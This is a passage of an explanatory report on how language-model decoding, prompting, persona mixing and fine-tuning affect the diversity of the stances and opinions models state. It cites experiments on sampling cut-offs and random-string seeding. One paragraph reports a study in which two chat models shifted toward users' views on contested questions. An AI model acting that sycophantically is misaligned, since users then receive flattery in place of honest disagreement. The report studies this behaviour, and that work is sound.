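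Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the top part of the ranking and discard the rest, so they rely on order calibration. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested order calibration by stopping models partway through a response, forcing a candidate next token, letting the models finish greedily and having a judge model score the results. In one story that began with "In", the candidate ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a sentence that scored 10 out of 10. The next candidate led to a garbled passage that scored 5, and one ranked around 10,000th scored 10 again. No cut-off can keep all the good candidates in such a list without also keeping bad ones. The judge's labels are approximate, since they matched human verdicts about 81% of the time.

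These losses multiply over a long text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the valid texts remain reachable. Larger models did slightly better but still had the problem.

An oracle, a test procedure with information that a real decoder would lack, gives a rough idea of how much diversity the usual sampling rules lose. For the first two steps, it sampled only from tokens already labelled valid, then let the model continue normally. Its outputs had an average semantic distance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cut-off. Each rule used its best settings that kept validity at 80% or more. The uncertainty on each figure is between 0.11 and 0.15, so the order of the rules is tentative.

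To test shape calibration, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits. A few answers received most of the probability. Raising the temperature spread probability more evenly among the valid answers, but the total probability of invalid answers grew quickly before the valid ones became equally likely.

A second oracle was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and kept that many from the top of the ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved perfect validity and diversity on the states task. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules failed because their thresholds didn't fall at the boundary between valid and invalid tokens. When the sum of the digits was also limited, even this oracle fell short, because the ranking mixed valid and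 invalid tokens.

The paper also proves a limit on what adjusting temperature alone can achieve, assuming that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the upper limit on diversity falls towards at most 1 in 2^m for a text with m open choices. With ten choices, that is about one in a thousand.

These experiments didn't test opinions, and their diversity score treats all valid answers as equally desirable. On whether 16-year-olds should vote, a perfect score would require a 50–50 split, which matches the public only if it is evenly divided. A forced yes-or-no question also avoids most of the ranking problem, because the two valid tokens are probably at the top. Top-k with k = 2 would then allow any temperature without invalid answers, although the split would still be arbitrary. The findings matter more for free text, where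 an uncommon stance may depend on an opening token ranked too low for any safe cut-off to keep.

### Choosing the stance before the words

A system can avoid some of these problems by choosing between stances instead of tokens. One way is to sample several answers, group them by meaning and then choose a group. This stops "No" from winning just because the affirmative answers are split between "Yes" and "Certainly". But picking the largest group is still a majority vote, so the stated stances remain nearly uniform. Drawing a group in proportion to its size gives the same split on average as neutral sampling.

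On a graded scale, the system could pick the median option instead of the most probable one. If a model gives 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% to the options from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", the median is "support", one step milder than the greedy answer. Picking the median makes the answers more moderate but no more varied.

Unlike grouping, drawing from a distribution that the model states can supply a view the model almost never samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code in which a random-number function picks one of the model's candidate responses, using the stated probabilities as weights. If the model stated a 60–40 split on votes at 16, for example, the software might draw "no", and a second prompt would then ask for the case against. Over many draws, the stances would follow the stated split even if the model wrote everything at temperature zero. This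 approach aims at distributional pluralism, but it can be no more accurate than the stated percentages.

The random draw happens outside the model because models are bad at choosing randomly. When Jang and colleagues told models to choose evenly between options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to choose more randomly. Its opinion prompts list each option with its target probability, and each test draws 250 answers. After training, the answers matched the targets more closely than with the best prompting method. Because the prompt supplies the percentages, this tests whether a model can sample from a given distribution, not whether it knows what people think.

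Changing the prompt may be enough. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. To split its answers 60–40 between "yes" and "no", a model could add up the string's character codes and answer "yes" if the total ends in 0 to 5 and "no" if it ends in 6 to 9. The string "k7Q" has the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, so the answer is "yes". Misaki and Akiba prove that with a long enough string, the choices come close to the target split even if the characters are somewhat predictable.

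They tested five models on a coin with a 30% chance of heads, in ten batches of 100 answers. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, multiplied by 1,000. A standard random-number generator scored 1.9 rather than 0 because even perfect sampling varies by chance.

| Model | Ordinary instruction | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 |
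| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o scored 117, the same as a model that answered "tails" every time would. With the random string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored close to the random-number generator. For a fair coin, answers under the ordinary instruction were already much more accurate, and the string made no clear difference for QwQ-32B.

The method doesn't require control over the temperature, which OpenAI didn't offer for o4-mini-high, so developers could also try it on current models with fixed settings. But the string has to vary between conversations, and under strict greedy decoding the same prompt would give the same string and the same stance every time. Software can avoid this problem by supplying a new string for each request, which Misaki and Akiba found also helped. Their method is unreliable on small models, typically those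 below 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong. It can also fail if a model uses only the first character, which may be the same in most strings.

The coin tests, like the opinion prompts in *Sample What You Say*, give the model its target. Misaki and Akiba also tested open-ended requests without a target, including requests for opinions taken from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of response variety. With an ordinary request for diversity, DeepSeek-R1 gave 4.35 distinct answers out of eight at T = 0.6 and 5.04 at T = 1.0. With a random string at T = 0.6, it gave 5.87. The benchmark's utility score, which also accounts for quality, was 4.92 at T = 1.0 and 4.35 with the string. The string therefore produced more variety in opinions, but not clearly more useful variety, and nothing tied the mix of answers to a population.

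### Mixing personas and models

Another way to choose the stance is to vary who the model speaks for. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) asks the model for a distribution of answers from the perspective of each of several population groups, then combines the distributions using data on the population's make-up. This requires no survey answers or retraining. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) assembles a set of prompted personas intended to span a population's preferences. Other systems train a separate model for each community and weight it by the community's size. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this relies on a strong and hard-to-test assumption that each model represents its community well.

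Mixing keeps differences between groups even under greedy decoding, but it can lose differences within them. Suppose 45% of a population belongs to group A, where 80% support votes at 16, and 55% belongs to group B, where 30% do, so overall support is 52.5%. If the model's answer probabilities match these figures, sampling neutrally for each simulated person reproduces the overall figure on average. Under greedy decoding, everyone in group A says "yes" and everyone in group B says "no", so support falls to 45% and a majority is now opposed.

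In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared ways of widening the range of opinions in simulations, using seven models and 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. Yao extracted each separate opinion from the responses and measured the average semantic distance between opinions. For a plain prompt at T = 0.7, this distance was between 0.54 and 0.63.

Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the distance by only 0.001 to 0.004 on the five models tested. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives increased it by at most 0.015. Giving each call a different occupation, with a sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased it by 0.028 to 0.084 on the same five models. More detailed personas did not consistently improve the result. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation reduced the distance on three of the seven models. Yao suggests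 that extra attributes may lead a model towards stereotypes.

Yao also compared single answers, three-turn interviews with one persona and group discussions between five personas. About 79% of the opinion clusters from interviews or discussions had no close match in the other format, compared with about 29% when Yao randomly split one set of answers in half. Running both formats therefore produced a wider range of opinions than running only the better one. Detailed personas increased the number of opinion categories by 82% in interviews and 46% in single answers, but by only 15% in discussions, where participants could see one another's replies.

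Modest leans barely change between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which makes the temperature result less surprising. Semantic distance is also not a count of stances. Yao acknowledges that the study measures which viewpoints appear, not whether they appear as often as in a real population. The results are therefore evidence about coverage, which matters for Overton pluralism, although Overton pluralism involves setting out the views in one response and here they are spread over many.

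### Retraining the model

Retraining can change the answer distribution itself. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on human answers to three opinion surveys. They measured how often two independent answers from a model to the same prompt would match, and compared this with how often the answers of two people from the same demographic group would match. Before training, three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Smaller datasets could move a model further from the human rate, and one model that started near it rose to 2.2 times that rate before recovering. A model can also match the human rate without matching human opinions, because a model split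 60–40 and a public split 40–60 both produce matching pairs 52% of the time. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a different method, in which a developer chooses a target spread of stances and the model is penalised during training for departing from it. The penalty applies to answers pooled across prompts, so a model could in principle meet the target while still giving one uniform answer to each question.

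### One view per user

Even if a model's answers match public opinion perfectly across users, each user sees only one view, chosen at random. With a 60–40 split, a user who asks again tomorrow has a 48% chance of getting a different answer. A friend who gave advice this way would seem unreliable, and the user can't see the distribution that is supposed to justify the answer.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism depends on what happens within a conversation. Their main concern is a model that agrees with every user. Its answers would reproduce the spread of views across users, but no user would meet serious disagreement. They want a model to present a contested view as one among several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o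 on contested questions, both models tended to shift towards the user's view, and their revisions were poor.

Random stances don't flatter users in this way, but they too can score well across a population even when individual conversations are one-sided. A developer could fix the inconsistency by drawing a stance once for each user and keeping it. The stance would still be arbitrary, and some users would see only the minority view for as long as they used the product.

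The case for random stances rests on their combined effect across many users. Suppose a million undecided people ask a model whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, and one in a hundred adopts the stance they read. If the model leans 60–40 towards "yes", greedy decoding moves 10,000 people to "yes" and nobody to "no". Neutral sampling moves about 6,000 to "yes" and 4,000 to "no", for a net shift of 2,000. The individual answers are no better, but the model's slight lean has much less influence on public opinion.

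This combined effect is the purpose of a survey simulation, and the objection about individual users doesn't apply there. For a chatbot, a single answer that sets out several views seems better whenever there is room for it. It gives each user the arguments on both sides, and it can stay the same from day to day. If it treats the views fairly, it also avoids the one-way push in the example. Random stances make more sense when the format allows only one position, such as an opening speech for a practice debate, and when the user knows the side was chosen at random.

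An answer that presents several views still requires decisions about which to include and how much space to give each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that including a view requires evidence that people hold it or can defend it, but not necessarily figures for how common it is. Decoding can also put the views in the same order every time, so that every user reads, for example, the case for votes at 16 first. Software can randomize the order, which varies the emphasis across users without hiding any views.
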